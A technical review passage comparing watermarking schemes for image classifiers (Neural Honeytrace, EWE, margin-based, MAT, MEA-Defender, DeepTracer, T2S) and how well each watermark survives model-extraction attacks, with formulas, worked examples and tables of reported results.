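Neural Honeytrace had the highest minimum on every dataset, but not always the highest average. DAWN's averages are artificially low because the test pooled all clients' triggers. DAWN's minimums came from an attack that averages the answers to several altered versions of each image. That attack works less well against Neural Honeytrace, whose answers to similar images also lean towards the target class.

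With hard labels, Neural Honeytrace's success rate ranged from 39% to 76%. The paper argues from information theory that other trigger watermarks should fail in this setting, because the task label already uses all the information a hard label can carry. But in the paper's own results, one of them, MEA-Defender, reached 98% and 92% in the two hard-label attacks on CUB-200, although it reached only 14% and 2% on CIFAR-100.

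Neural Honeytrace's watermark is strong partly because the scheme changes the API's answers a great deal. On CUB-200, plain copying with random images produced a surrogate with 43% accuracy, compared with 73% or more under the other schemes. The watermark is weaker when the attacker has better images. When the attacker queried the CIFAR-10 victim with CIFAR-10 images instead of unrelated ones, the watermark's average success rate fell from 59% to 29%, and plain copying gave a surrogate with 89% accuracy instead of 83%. This would be expected, since the scheme changes answers less when the victim is confident.

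### How many test queries the owner needs

A low success rate can still prove copying if the owner tests enough triggers. *Neural Honeytrace* estimates the number as

N = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is now the watermark success rate, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates that the owner will accept. For a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 1% chance of missing a real copy, 2(z₁ + z₂)² is about 77. A success rate of 10% then requires 7,730 queries.

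For the worst attack on any of the four datasets, the formula gives 1,857 queries for Neural Honeytrace and 193,252 for MEA-Defender. A separate comparison on CUB-200 lists 590 and 24,156, but both figures are half of what the formula gives.

The formula also overstates the advantage. It assumes that individual test results have a standard deviation of 1, but for a yes-or-no result the standard deviation is at most 0.5, and much less when "yes" is rare. The owner therefore needs at most a quarter as many queries as the formula gives, and the overestimate is largest for the weakest watermarks. If independent models almost never give the target class, using a standard test for comparing two proportions reduces the worst-case gap from a factor of about 104 to about 13.

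## How do entangled watermarks tie the mark to the task?

Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains the watermark into the victim model. It makes the network process trigger inputs much like ordinary ones, so that a surrogate learns the model's behavior on both.

### The neurons behind an ordinary watermark

EWE was motivated by the finding, described in the first section, that an ordinary watermark and the task mostly use different neurons. Jia and colleagues suggest that the watermark in their small digit classifier needed fewer neurons than the task because detecting a white square is easier than recognizing handwritten digits. They saw the same division in a larger network with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and two fully connected layers.

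In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same separation in a deeper image classifier that used abstract art as its triggers. Their heat maps show ordinary images and triggers activating different regions of the network.

However, sharing neurons is not enough to preserve the mark. In the two-input network from the first section, the term that produced the mark contributed to every ordinary answer, and the surrogate still lost the mark. EWE also aims to make a trigger input's pattern of activations, called its representation, resemble that of ordinary inputs from the class that the owner has chosen as the trigger's answer. It does this at each chosen layer.

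### Measuring how far two groups overlap

To train a network towards this resemblance, the owner needs a measure that rises as the two groups of representations mix. EWE uses the soft nearest neighbour loss, which Salakhutdinov and Hinton introduced in 2007. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) added an adjustable temperature to it.

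Suppose you take one point and pick another at random as its neighbour, with nearby points much more likely to be picked than distant ones. If the groups lie far apart, the neighbour almost always comes from the point's own group. If they overlap, it often comes from the other group. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of picking a neighbour from the same group, averaged over all points:

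SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(Sᵢ / Aᵢ)

Sᵢ = Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T), summed over the other points j in the same group as i

Aᵢ = Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / T), summed over all other points k

Here N is the number of points, xᵢ is the representation of input i, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two representations, and T is the temperature.

In a small example, two trigger inputs lie on a line at 0 and 1, T is 1, and two inputs of the target class move towards them.

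| Trigger inputs | Target-class inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 4 and 5 | 0.0002 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.38 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.13 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1.55 |

In the second row, the trigger input at 1 has one neighbour from each group at distance 1, so the chance of picking a neighbour from its own group is just under one half. In the last row, that chance is about 21% for every point, because the nearest neighbour always belongs to the other group. When two large groups of equal size are fully mixed, about half of a point's neighbours come from its own group, and the loss is close to log 2, or 0.69. The values in the table go higher because each point has only one other member of its group.

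The temperature sets how much distant points count. At T = 100, the groups in the first row score 1.00 and those in the last row score 1.10, so the loss hardly distinguishes separate groups from identical ones. Frosst and colleagues use gradient descent to find the temperature that gives the lowest loss, instead of choosing one by hand. EWE also adjusts the temperature during training, and in the 2020 tests the starting value had little effect on whether the watermark could be detected.

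A classifier can mix groups in its hidden layers and still work, because only the last layers have to separate the classes, while earlier layers can look for features that several classes share. When Frosst and colleagues mixed the real classes in the hidden layers in their 2019 experiments, average accuracy rose slightly, from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. EWE is a harder case, because it mixes a class with inputs that don't naturally belong to it.

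### The training loss

EWE subtracts the overlap from the usual classification loss, so that minimising the total pushes the overlap up:

L = CE(X, Y) − κ · Σₗ SNNL([W⁽ˡ⁾, C⁽ˡ⁾], G, T⁽ˡ⁾)

CE is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the labels Y of the inputs X. W stands for the trigger inputs and C for ordinary inputs of the target class. The superscript (l) denotes their representations at layer l, and each layer has its own temperature T⁽ˡ⁾. G records whether each input belongs to W or C, not which class the model predicts. The weight κ sets how much the overlap counts relative to classification.

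With κ at 0.1 and a single layer, moving the target-class inputs in the table from 4 and 5 to 1 and 2 lowers the total loss by about 0.11 if the cross-entropy stays the same. The move still lowers the total loss if the cross-entropy rises by less than that. Increasing κ strengthens the watermark but eventually reduces the model's accuracy.

Images with the trigger and target-class inputs should receive the same label, so the model doesn't have to separate those two groups at its output. The difficulty comes from the source class, from which the owner took the images before adding the trigger. A 3 with a white square in the corner still looks like a 3, and the model must still output "3" when the square is missing.

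The formula sums over all layers, but the experiments used only some of them. In the small image classifiers, Jia and colleagues measured the overlap after both convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer. In ResNet-18, they used the outputs of the last three blocks. They observed that entangling only the last layers seemed to be enough, and that accuracy was slightly higher when they left some layers out.

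### From choosing classes to training the model

The owner first chooses a source class and a target class. The source images can come from the model's own task or from another dataset, such as handwritten digits for a clothing classifier. An unmarked model should be unlikely to confuse the source images with the target class, or it will match the watermark by accident.

In 2020, Jia and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of source and target classes on each of three datasets, with the other settings fixed. The copies stayed accurate, but some pairs left a much weaker mark than others. On Fashion MNIST, the mark was stronger when the two classes' average images were more alike, presumably because similar groups are easier to mix. They found no such pattern for spoken words. The owner therefore wants a target class close enough to the source to entangle but not so close that an unmarked model confuses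 the two.

Next, the owner places the trigger, such as a small square, on the image. A badly placed trigger can turn the image into a real example of the target class. For example, a horizontal bar near the top of a 1 makes it look like a 7, so even an unmarked model might classify it as a 7. To choose the position, EWE computes how strongly each pixel affects the soft nearest neighbour loss. It then slides the trigger's shape across the resulting gradient map and puts the trigger where the response is largest.

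An optional step adjusts the whole trigger image:

W′ = W + ε · sign(∇f)

Here ε is a small step size and ∇f is the gradient of a function f with respect to the image. EWE alternates between two choices of f. When f is the cross-entropy of a separate, unmarked model for the target class, the step makes that model less likely to give the owner's chosen answer, which reduces false matches. When f is the soft nearest neighbour loss, the step moves the triggers closer to the target class in the network's representations and makes them easier to entangle. EWE takes more steps of the first kind than the second. The main extraction tests used this optional adjustment.

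Training then alternates between the task and the watermark. The model trains on r batches of ordinary data with κ set to zero, so the loss covers only classification. It then trains with κ above zero on one batch of triggers and real target-class inputs, all labelled as the target class. EWE updates the temperatures after each round and repeats the cycle until the loss stops improving.

In 2020 experiments on Fashion MNIST, extraction removed the watermark when the ratio r was above 3, and accuracy fell sharply when r was below 1. Longer training helped at first, but the balance between watermark strength and accuracy stopped improving after about 60 passes through the data.

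### Does more overlap help the mark survive?

EWE training does bring the triggers and real examples of the target class together. Jia and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of a digit classifier in two dimensions. With ordinary watermark training, the triggers formed a separate cluster. With EWE, they overlapped with the real 7s, which were the target class. The two groups also activated similar neurons, and the similarity increased in deeper layers. Another measure of similarity between the two groups' representations rose as κ increased.

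In 2025, Xiao and colleagues tested whether this kind of overlap predicts how much of the watermark reaches the copy. At each layer, they averaged the representations of the triggers and of the ordinary inputs, then took the cosine similarity between the two averages, ignoring its sign. This is 0 if the averages point in perpendicular directions and 1 if they lie along the same line. Their entanglement score was the lowest value across the layers, because they argued that one layer with no similarity is enough to block the transfer.

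They support this with a proof for a linear model. If the answers an attacker collects are all perpendicular to the victim's answers on some other set of inputs, the attacker cannot reproduce those other answers. A deep network isn't linear, so the proof gives a reason to expect the effect but doesn't establish it. Their experiments with several watermarks and backdoors showed the same tendency, and marks with a score below 0.3 transferred much less well. Even a plain sticker trigger transferred when its score was high, so the trigger's appearance seems to matter less than how the network represents it.

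The same study tried EWE's soft nearest neighbour loss on a different watermark, which assigns images from outside the task to one chosen class. Adding the loss raised the entanglement score from 0.19 to 0.85 and the watermark success rate in the copy from 57% to 73%. Directly maximising the cosine similarity worked better, giving a score of 0.92 and a success rate of 92% with a smaller drop in accuracy.

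However, the entanglement score doesn't fully explain whether a watermark survives copying. In another version, Xiao and colleagues left out the entanglement term and trained the model so that its triggers would stay clustered after copying. The entanglement score was only 0.04, yet the copy gave the chosen answer for 69% of the triggers.

### What survived extraction in 2020

Jia and colleagues compared EWE with an ordinary watermark trained only with cross-entropy. Their attacker queried the victim with the victim's own training inputs and gave the surrogate the same architecture. The table shows the watermark success rate in the surrogate, with standard deviations.

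| Dataset | Network | Ordinary watermark | EWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small convolutional | 0.31% ± 0.23 | 65.68% ± 10.89 |
| Fashion MNIST | small convolutional | 8.96% ± 8.28 | 58.10% ± 12.95 |
| Speech Commands | recurrent | 3.55% ± 1.89 | 41.65% ± 22.39 |
| Fashion MNIST | ResNet-18 | 5.68% ± 11.78 | 24.63% ± 17.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 7.83% ± 14.23 | 18.74% ± 12.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 8.31% ± 15.10 | 21.55% ± 9.76 |

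Speech Commands is a collection of short recordings of spoken words, which a recurrent network processes step by step. On average, 38% of the mark survived with EWE and 6% with the ordinary watermark. The paper's text gives EWE's range as 18% to 60%, which doesn't fit the 65.68% for MNIST. The range is probably wrong, because the average of 38.39% stated in the same passage matches the six figures in the table.

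These rates already have the false-match rate subtracted. If a surrogate gives the chosen answer on 28% of the triggers and an unmarked model does so on 9%, the table lists 19%. The subtraction makes the comparison fairer, but it hides how often unmarked models matched. It can also produce results below zero.

EWE's advantage is much larger than the variation between runs for the three smaller networks, but the spreads overlap for the three ResNets. On CIFAR-10, the range within one standard deviation of the average is 6% to 31% for EWE and −6% to 22% for the ordinary watermark. EWE's average is higher, but an owner who trained a single model could easily get a mark no stronger than an ordinary one.

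EWE's watermark was already weak in the CIFAR-10 victim model, at a rate of only 25.74%, and the copy kept almost three-quarters of that. The ResNet for Fashion MNIST learned the mark well, at 94.24%, but the rate fell to 24.63% after extraction. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 67.87% to 21.55%. A better way of planting the mark might therefore have helped on CIFAR-10, while the other two ResNets needed a mark that transferred better.

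### Residual connections and large numbers of classes

A ResNet is built from blocks, each with a residual connection that adds the block's input to its output. If a block receives x, it passes on F(x) + x, where F is the calculation inside the block. This makes deep networks easier to train, but it also carries differences between inputs forward.

Suppose some feature has the value 5 for a trigger and 2 for an ordinary input of the target class. The shortcut passes on the difference of 3, so the block can make the two outputs equal only if F gives a value 3 lower for the trigger. A layer without a shortcut could ignore the feature.

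Triggers initially share few features with the target class, so there are many differences to cancel. According to Jia and colleagues, raising κ to force the groups together can make the model misclassify ordinary inputs from the source and target classes. Depth alone doesn't seem to cause the problem, since they could still entangle watermarks in deep convolutional networks without shortcuts. For ResNets, they took triggers from other datasets, such as photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR models. These were still hard to entangle but reduced accuracy less.

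They also found that EWE is sensitive to the number of classes. As they added CIFAR-100 classes to the task, models with either watermark fell further behind unmarked models in accuracy, although EWE kept the stronger mark. They suspect that a network with more classes has more clusters in its representations, making it harder to bring two chosen clusters together without disturbing the others. They didn't test this explanation and left scaling EWE to complex tasks as an open problem.

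### Later tests disagree

Later researchers have used EWE as a standard baseline, with very different results. In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on ResNet-18 over five runs. The next table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of earlier studies. Only the 2020 figures have the false-match rate subtracted.

| Test | Network | Victim model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2020 | ResNet-18 | 26% | 19% |
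| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | VGG-like | 19% | 13% with soft labels, 5% with hard labels |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 99.7% and 99.3% in two attacks |
| Mei and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-18 | 100% | 15% with soft labels, 0.6% with hard labels |

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile. Both groups planted the mark almost perfectly in the same type of network on the same dataset, yet one found nearly all of it in the copy and the other found little. Both results show that a ResNet can learn EWE's mark on CIFAR-10, so residual connections don't always prevent a model from learning it.

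Differences between the triggers may explain part of the gap. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, unmarked models already assigned 17.5% of the triggers to the target class, while Mei and colleagues report 0%. Triggers that an unmarked model sometimes assigns to the target class are probably easier to pass on to an extracted model. But subtracting the 17.5% from Xiao and colleagues' result still leaves about 82 percentage points, so this can't explain the whole gap.

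The attacks also used different queries. Mei and colleagues sent 50,000 images from the victim's training set, while Xiao and colleagues sent 25,000 images, a small share of them task images and the rest unrelated images from ImageNet. No experiment has varied the triggers and the queries separately for EWE. Xiao and colleagues found less of the mark, about 60%, in the copies on ImageNette with the larger ResNet-50.

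The number of classes had a less consistent effect than the 2020 results suggested. With soft labels, Mei and colleagues measured rates of 51% ± 17 on CIFAR-100 and 44% ± 21 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), well above their 15% ± 9 on CIFAR-10. With hard labels, the rates fell to 4% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on Tiny-ImageNet. An owner who returns only hard labels to make copying harder may therefore also keep most of EWE's mark out of the copy.

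Entanglement made much less difference when the attacker generated artificial queries. Mei and colleagues ran such an attack with 20 million queries. On CIFAR-10, the copies gave the chosen answer on 87% of EWE's triggers and 85% of an ordinary watermark's. Artificial queries can be very different from ordinary images, so some probably fall in the region where even a separate watermark affects the answers.

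Yang and colleagues used the same attack on CIFAR-10 and found only 1% of EWE's mark in the copy with soft labels. Their copy was 18% accurate, compared with 88% in the 2026 test, so the attack had barely copied the task.

A high match rate on the triggers can also be misleading. When Yang and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 model with queries altered using gradients, the surrogate assigned 80% of the triggers to the target class, although the victim assigned only 19% of them to it. The surrogate was 54% accurate and may simply have assigned many unfamiliar images to that class. To show that the extra matches came from the watermark, the test would have needed a comparison with an equally inaccurate surrogate copied from an unmarked model.

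## How do margins and better-chosen triggers help a watermark survive copying?

An entangled watermark moves a group of trigger inputs towards the ordinary inputs of one class. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, instead enlarged the region around each trigger in which the victim model gives the owner's chosen answer. A surrogate only roughly reproduces the victim's class boundaries, so a trigger well inside its region is more likely to survive the copying errors. Later designs changed which inputs serve as triggers, and the newest one trains the victim against a practice copy.

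### Ordinary images with random labels

For CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues drew 100 images at random from a held-out part of the training set and gave each a random wrong label. One truck might be labelled "frog" and another "cat". The triggers have no added pattern and no common target class. An attacker who had the same 100 images would still face 9¹⁰⁰ possible ways of labelling them.

A model learns such triggers easily through ordinary training, but they don't survive extraction. In a 2023 test, the victim model gave the owner's chosen answer on all 100 triggers, while a surrogate with 90.6% accuracy gave it on none. According to Kim and colleagues, a truck labelled "frog" is an outlier, and training changes the network's predictions only in a small region around it, so the image ends up close to the decision boundary. The attacker never queries that image, and the surrogate classifies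 it as a truck.

### A boundary on a line

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is A below 0.50 and B above it. The owner picks 0.62 as a trigger and labels it A. If the victim model has a single boundary, training must move that boundary above 0.62.

An attacker now queries 0.40, 0.48, 0.56, 0.64, 0.72 and 0.80, and puts the surrogate's boundary halfway between the last A and the first B.

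| | Victim's boundary | Answers at 0.56, 0.64, 0.72 | Surrogate's boundary | Surrogate's answer at 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.63 | A, B, B | 0.60 | B (mark lost) |
| Margin of 0.05 | 0.67 | A, A, B | 0.68 | A (mark kept) |

The queries are 0.08 apart, so the surrogate's boundary can be wrong by at most 0.04. A trigger with a margin above 0.04 always survives, while one with a margin of 0.01 survives only by chance. With the larger margin, the victim also misclassifies a wider range of ordinary inputs, from 0.50 to 0.67 instead of from 0.50 to 0.63.

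### Training on the worst nearby input

To widen the margin, the owner trains the model on the version of each trigger that it currently handles worst. The objective is

min over θ of: L(θ; D) + λ · (1/m) Σ max ℓ(h(x + δ), y′), with the maximum taken over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, h for its answers and L(θ; D) for the loss on the ordinary training data D. The sum runs over the m triggers x with their chosen labels y′, and ℓ is the loss on one input. The change δ may alter each pixel by at most ε, and λ sets how much the watermark counts in the total loss.

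The inner maximisation searches for the small change δ that makes the model least likely to give the chosen answer. Training starts with δ = 0 and takes five steps that raise the loss, each changing pixels by 1/255 of the brightness range. After each step, it clips δ to the limit of 5/255. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered trigger and on a batch of ordinary images. Engineers use the same procedure, called adversarial training, to make classifiers resist small malicious changes, but here it applies only to the triggers.

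In the one-dimensional example, suppose the victim gives A a probability of σ((b − x)/0.02), where b is its boundary and σ is the logistic function. With b at 0.63, the loss at the trigger, 0.62, is 0.47. Within 0.05 of the trigger, the loss is highest at 0.67, where it is 2.13. Ordinary training reduces only the loss at the trigger, but margin training reduces the highest loss nearby, which pushes the boundary further.

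In the example, the query at 0.64 landed inside the enlarged region. With real images, an attacker's queries practically never do, because two different photographs almost always differ by far more than 5/255 per pixel. Enlarging the region must therefore help by changing the victim's answers to inputs outside it.

Kim and colleagues explain the effect in terms of the model's internal features. In a small synthetic experiment, ordinary training left the trigger apart from the other points in the hidden layer, while margin training placed it among the points of its assigned class. A surrogate that learns the victim's behavior on ordinary members of that class should then treat the trigger the same way. The result resembles what EWE is designed to produce, although the margin training objective has no term for overlap.

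They also estimated an upper bound on the triggers' margin. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it was 0.0232 in the victim and 0.0094, about 40% as large, in a surrogate trained on soft labels. A more precise attack copied more of the watermark. When the attacker also trained on queries slightly altered to change the victim's answers as much as possible, the surrogate matched 98% of the triggers.

Average margins don't fully explain how many triggers a surrogate matches. Two other surrogates in the same study had nearly equal margins, 0.0078 and 0.0080, but matched 51% and 73% of the triggers.

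### The copying tests of 2023

Kim and colleagues let the attacker query the victim with the victim's training images, excluding the triggers, and train a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim, a ResNet-34. They tried three attacks: extraction with soft labels, extraction with hard labels, and distillation, in which the surrogate learns from both the soft labels and the images' true labels.

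They compared their scheme with EWE and with randomized smoothing, which trains a mark to withstand limited changes to the victim's weights. The table gives watermark success rates over three runs.

| Dataset and scheme | Victim | Soft labels | Hard labels | Distillation with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, margin-based | 100% | 82% ± 1 | 51% ± 5 | 73% ± 7 |
| CIFAR-10, EWE | 27% ± 8 | 51% ± 6 | 36% ± 6 | 2% ± 1 |
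| CIFAR-10, randomized smoothing | 96% ± 5 | 8% ± 4 | 6% ± 1 | 3% ± 0 |
| CIFAR-100, margin-based | 100% | 71% ± 8 | 40% ± 9 | 63% ± 10 |
| CIFAR-100, EWE | 68% ± 10 | 31% ± 11 | 15% ± 6 | 6% ± 3 |
| CIFAR-100, randomized smoothing | 99% ± 2 | 3% ± 2 | 4% ± 4 | 2% ± 1 |

The margin-based mark clearly survived copying better than randomized smoothing, although smoothing had marked the victim almost as well. The comparison with EWE on CIFAR-10 is less informative, because EWE had marked only 27% of the triggers in the victim. The EWE surrogate matched more triggers than the victim did, so some of those matches probably did not come from the watermark.

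Distillation should weaken the watermark because the true labels contradict it. EWE's mark almost disappeared, but the margin-based mark survived better than it did with hard labels. The strength of this attack is unclear because the paper's main text puts the true labels' weight in training at 70%, while its appendix puts it at 30%. The appendix also shows that the mark weakens as this weight increases.

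Two further baselines, dataset inference and embedded external features, test statistically whether a suspected model shows traces of the owner's training images or of restyled versions of them. Neither uses a trigger set. On the CIFAR-10 surrogates, their p-values were between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁸ for the margin-based triggers. A smaller p-value means chance is a less plausible explanation for the result.

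When the attacker queried the CIFAR-10 victim with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the surrogate was only 64% accurate but still matched 72% of the triggers. House numbers look nothing like the triggers, so this supports the idea that a surrogate can learn the watermark from the victim's answers to very different inputs. Changing the surrogate's architecture weakened the watermark more. A VGG11 surrogate, a plain network without residual connections, was 86% accurate but matched only 32% of the triggers.

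Other groups later found less of the margin-based mark in copies of CIFAR-10 models.

| Test | Attacker's queries | Victim's network | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | victim's training images | ResNet-34 | 82% | 51% |
| Li, Maharana and Guo (2024), in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features* | CIFAR-10 images the victim had not trained on | ResNet-18 | 46% | 10% |
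| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | Knockoff Nets | VGG-like | 22% | 18% |

In the 2025 test, an unmarked model already matched 10% of the triggers, so little of the mark remained. Li and colleagues argue that the margin-based scheme depends on the attacker using the victim's training images. The 72% that survived queries with house numbers in 2023 doesn't fit that claim well, though Li and colleagues measured only 39% in a similar test. The studies also used different networks and training settings, and both later groups were testing a rival to their own scheme.

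### Images that already resemble two classes

Li and colleagues' scheme, MAT, uses triggers that are meant to be easier to pass on to a surrogate. These are images with features of more than one class, which they call multi-view data. In their example, a horse has the colouring of a dog. If the owner labels it "dog", the victim can learn the label by relying more on colour, which is also a feature of real dogs. The victim's answers to ordinary dog photographs then reflect this reliance, and a surrogate that learns it from those answers will also call the horse a dog.

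They illustrate this with a linear classifier in which each class has one feature and the features don't overlap. Suppose a horse image contains 0.8 of the horse feature and 0.2 of the dog feature. With equal weights and no other terms, the scores are 0.8 for horse and 0.2 for dog. To output "dog", the model must weight the dog feature more than four times as heavily as the horse feature. An image with 0.55 of the horse feature and 0.45 of the dog feature needs a ratio of only about 1.2, so the owner can plant the label with a much smaller change to the model. Features in a deep network do overlap, so the example shows how transfer could happen but doesn't prove that it will.

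To find suitable images, MAT first trains an unmarked model and computes a value for each training image:

LM = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the true class)

An image that scores 6.0 for horse and 5.5 for dog has an LM of −0.5, while one that scores 12 for horse and 3 for dog has an LM of −9. MAT takes the 100 images with the highest LMs and labels each with its highest-scoring wrong class. These images already have small margins, so the boundary needs to move only a short way to fit the new labels.

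MAT then trains the victim with an extra loss term, α times the average distance between each trigger's features and the mean features of its new class. It recalculates the class means after every pass through the data. The term has much the same purpose as EWE's overlap loss, but it pulls each trigger's features towards a single point.

In the 2024 tests, the victim model was trained on half of each training set, and the attacker queried it with the other half. The victim and surrogate were both ResNet-18 models for the CIFAR datasets and both vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, for ImageNet. Each cell gives the watermark success rate with soft labels, then with hard labels.

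| Dataset | Random triggers, ordinary training | Margin-based | MAT without the feature term | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% / 4% | 46% / 10% | 52% / 37% | 74% / 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 62% / 9% | 77% / 9% |
| ImageNet | 1% / 4% | 9% / 1% | 82% / 10% | 82% / 6% |

The low hard-label figures on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are weak evidence about the watermark, because those surrogates were only about 15% and 6% accurate. With soft labels, most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the choice of triggers, and the feature term made no difference on ImageNet.

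MAT's success depends on both the images it selects and the new labels it gives them. On CIFAR-10, replacing the selected images with random ones cut its success rate from 74% to 12%. Keeping the selected images but giving them random wrong labels cut it to 32%. Suitable images are also scarce. When Li and colleagues doubled the trigger set from 100 to 200 images, the number of matches in the surrogate rose only from 75 to 88.

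The images that MAT selects are also the ones an independent model is most likely to get wrong, often with the label the owner chose. The significance tests suggest that this happened. On CIFAR-10, the margin-based scheme's 46% gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. MAT without the feature term matched 37% after hard-label extraction, but its p-value was about 0.1, so the result was not clearly different from that of an unmarked model.

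### Triggers assembled from several classes

An owner can also build trigger images from features of several classes. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combines images from two source classes, such as an airplane and a car, and labels the result as a third class. The owner can paste parts of the images together, blend them or alternate stripes, and keeps the method secret along with the source and target classes. An attacker who copies the whole task has to query both source classes, so the surrogate learns the features that make up the trigger.

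MEA-Defender's training combines three losses:

- The utility loss keeps the model accurate on ordinary images.
- The watermark loss makes the model assign the triggers to the target class while keeping their output features within the range that the source classes produce.
- The evasion loss covers images that combine the same two classes in other ways. It trains the model to give these one of their true labels, so that only the secret combination produces the owner's answer.

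An algorithm adjusts the weights of the three losses automatically during training.

In 2024, Lv and colleagues tested their watermark, MEA-Defender, against four extraction attacks on six models and five datasets covering images, text and speech. Some of the models were self-supervised, meaning they learn features from unlabelled data. The watermark's success rate in the surrogates averaged 83%, and 64% when the surrogate's architecture differed from the victim's. They treated any rate above 30% as a sign of copying. In a comparison using a surrogate with a different architecture, MEA-Defender's rate was 84% and EWE's was 3%.

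Later results varied much more. In 2025, Yang and colleagues ran Knockoff Nets against MEA-Defender on CIFAR-10 and found a success rate of 92% with soft labels but 36% with hard labels. On CIFAR-100, it was zero with both. In 2026, Mei and colleagues tried to include MEA-Defender in their comparison but could not get a reliable baseline. The original paper gives both 84% and 71% for CIFAR-10 under what they regarded as identical conditions, and the released code gave them lower rates than most of the published ones.

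Yang and colleagues' DeepTracer extends the idea of combined images by building each trigger from four source classes. It shrinks one image from each class to a quarter of its original size and joins the four. This keeps each picture whole, whereas cropping or cutting it into stripes discards some of its features. In tests before any selection of triggers, the success rate in the surrogate was 92% with two source classes, 95% with four and 82% with eight, where each picture retains very little resolution.

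The four classes should cover as much of the task as possible. DeepTracer averages the features of each class in an unmarked model, groups these averages into four clusters and takes the class nearest the centre of each cluster. For CIFAR-10, this selected airplane, cat, horse and truck. The target label is the class to which the unmarked model assigns the lowest probability for the combined images, here frog, whereas MAT uses the most likely wrong class. Compared with random selection, DeepTracer's class selection raised the success rate in surrogates by about nine percentage points and lowered the false-match rate by about four.

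During training, DeepTracer adds two terms that depend on the distance between an input's features fᵢ and the class averages cⱼ:

- ‖fᵢ − c_y‖², which pulls the input towards the average of its assigned class y
- max(0, m − ‖fᵢ − cⱼ‖)², summed over the other classes, which pushes the input away from any class average closer than a set distance m

These terms apply to ordinary inputs as well as triggers. DeepTracer pulls the triggers towards the target class, whereas MEA-Defender pulls them towards the source classes. Yang and colleagues consider the conflict between MEA-Defender's training aims one of its weaknesses.

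After training, the owner runs a practice extraction to produce a surrogate model. The owner then keeps only the triggers that both the marked model and the practice surrogate assign to the target class but an unmarked model does not. From these, DeepTracer selects the 2,000 on which the practice surrogate is most confident. This filtering doesn't change the marked model, so an owner could also apply it to other trigger-based watermarks.

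On CIFAR-10, the success rate in a soft-label Knockoff Nets surrogate rose from 82% without the two distance terms to 95% with them, and to 99% after filtering. With hard labels, the success rate after filtering was 75%. The tested surrogate and the practice surrogate were both AlexNets, an older image network with a different architecture from the victim's. Practice surrogates with other architectures still gave success rates of 97% to 98%.

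DeepTracer's success rate depended heavily on the number of queries, rising from 31% with 200,000 to over 90% with a million. On CIFAR-100, it was 100% with both soft and hard labels, but when the attacker generated queries with the older gradient-based method, it fell to 37% with soft labels and 32% with hard labels. The surrogates from that attack were at most 26% accurate.

### Training against a practice theft

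DeepTracer uses a practice surrogate to select triggers after training. T2S ("Tuning to Survive") uses a surrogate to change the victim model itself. Mei and colleagues start with two copies of the network, one trained with an ordinary watermark and an unmarked one that serves as the surrogate.

Each round has two steps. First, the practice surrogate learns from the victim's soft labels on a batch of ordinary images:

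θₛ ← θₛ − η · ∂L_KD/∂θₛ

Here θₛ stands for the surrogate's weights, η for the size of the step and L_KD for the difference between the two models' answers. T2S then tests the surrogate on the triggers and calculates its loss there, L_WM. It changes the victim's weights θᵥ in the direction that would have made the surrogate do better:

θᵥ ← θᵥ − μ · (∂L_WM/∂θᵥ + α · ∂L_task/∂θᵥ)

L_task is the victim's ordinary classification loss, α sets its weight and μ is the step size.

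The victim's weights affect L_WM only through the answers that the surrogate copies. T2S therefore has to calculate how a change in the victim would have changed the surrogate's last training step:

∂L_WM/∂θᵥ = ∂L_WM/∂θₛ · ∂θₛ/∂θᵥ

For example, suppose each model were a single number and each copying step moved the surrogate's number a tenth of the way towards the victim's. Raising the victim's number by 1 would raise the surrogate's by 0.1. If the surrogate needed a higher number to recognise the triggers, T2S would raise the victim's. In a real network, calculating this effect requires second derivatives, because the copying step already contains a first derivative.

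An earlier scheme, SSW, also used a practice surrogate, but it adjusted the triggers and retrained the victim on them. T2S keeps the triggers fixed, so it can work with different kinds of triggers. By default, it takes images of one class, adds a pattern that an unmarked model strongly associates with that class, and labels them as another class. For CIFAR-10, the triggers are 500 truck images with a truck-like pattern added and the label "frog".

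Mei and colleagues compared the success rate with and without the practice theft for three kinds of trigger. They used soft-label extraction on CIFAR-10.

| Triggers | Ordinary watermark training | With T2S |
|---|---|---|
| Images from outside the task | 52% ± 7 | 94% ± 2 |
| Combined images from two classes | 31% ± 15 | 99.7% ± 0.1 |
| Class images with an added pattern | 4% ± 3 | 99.9% ± 0.2 |

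The pattern triggers did worst under ordinary training and best with T2S, so most of the gain came from the simulated extraction. However, the simulation was very similar to this test, since in both the attacker had the victim's architecture, training images and soft labels.

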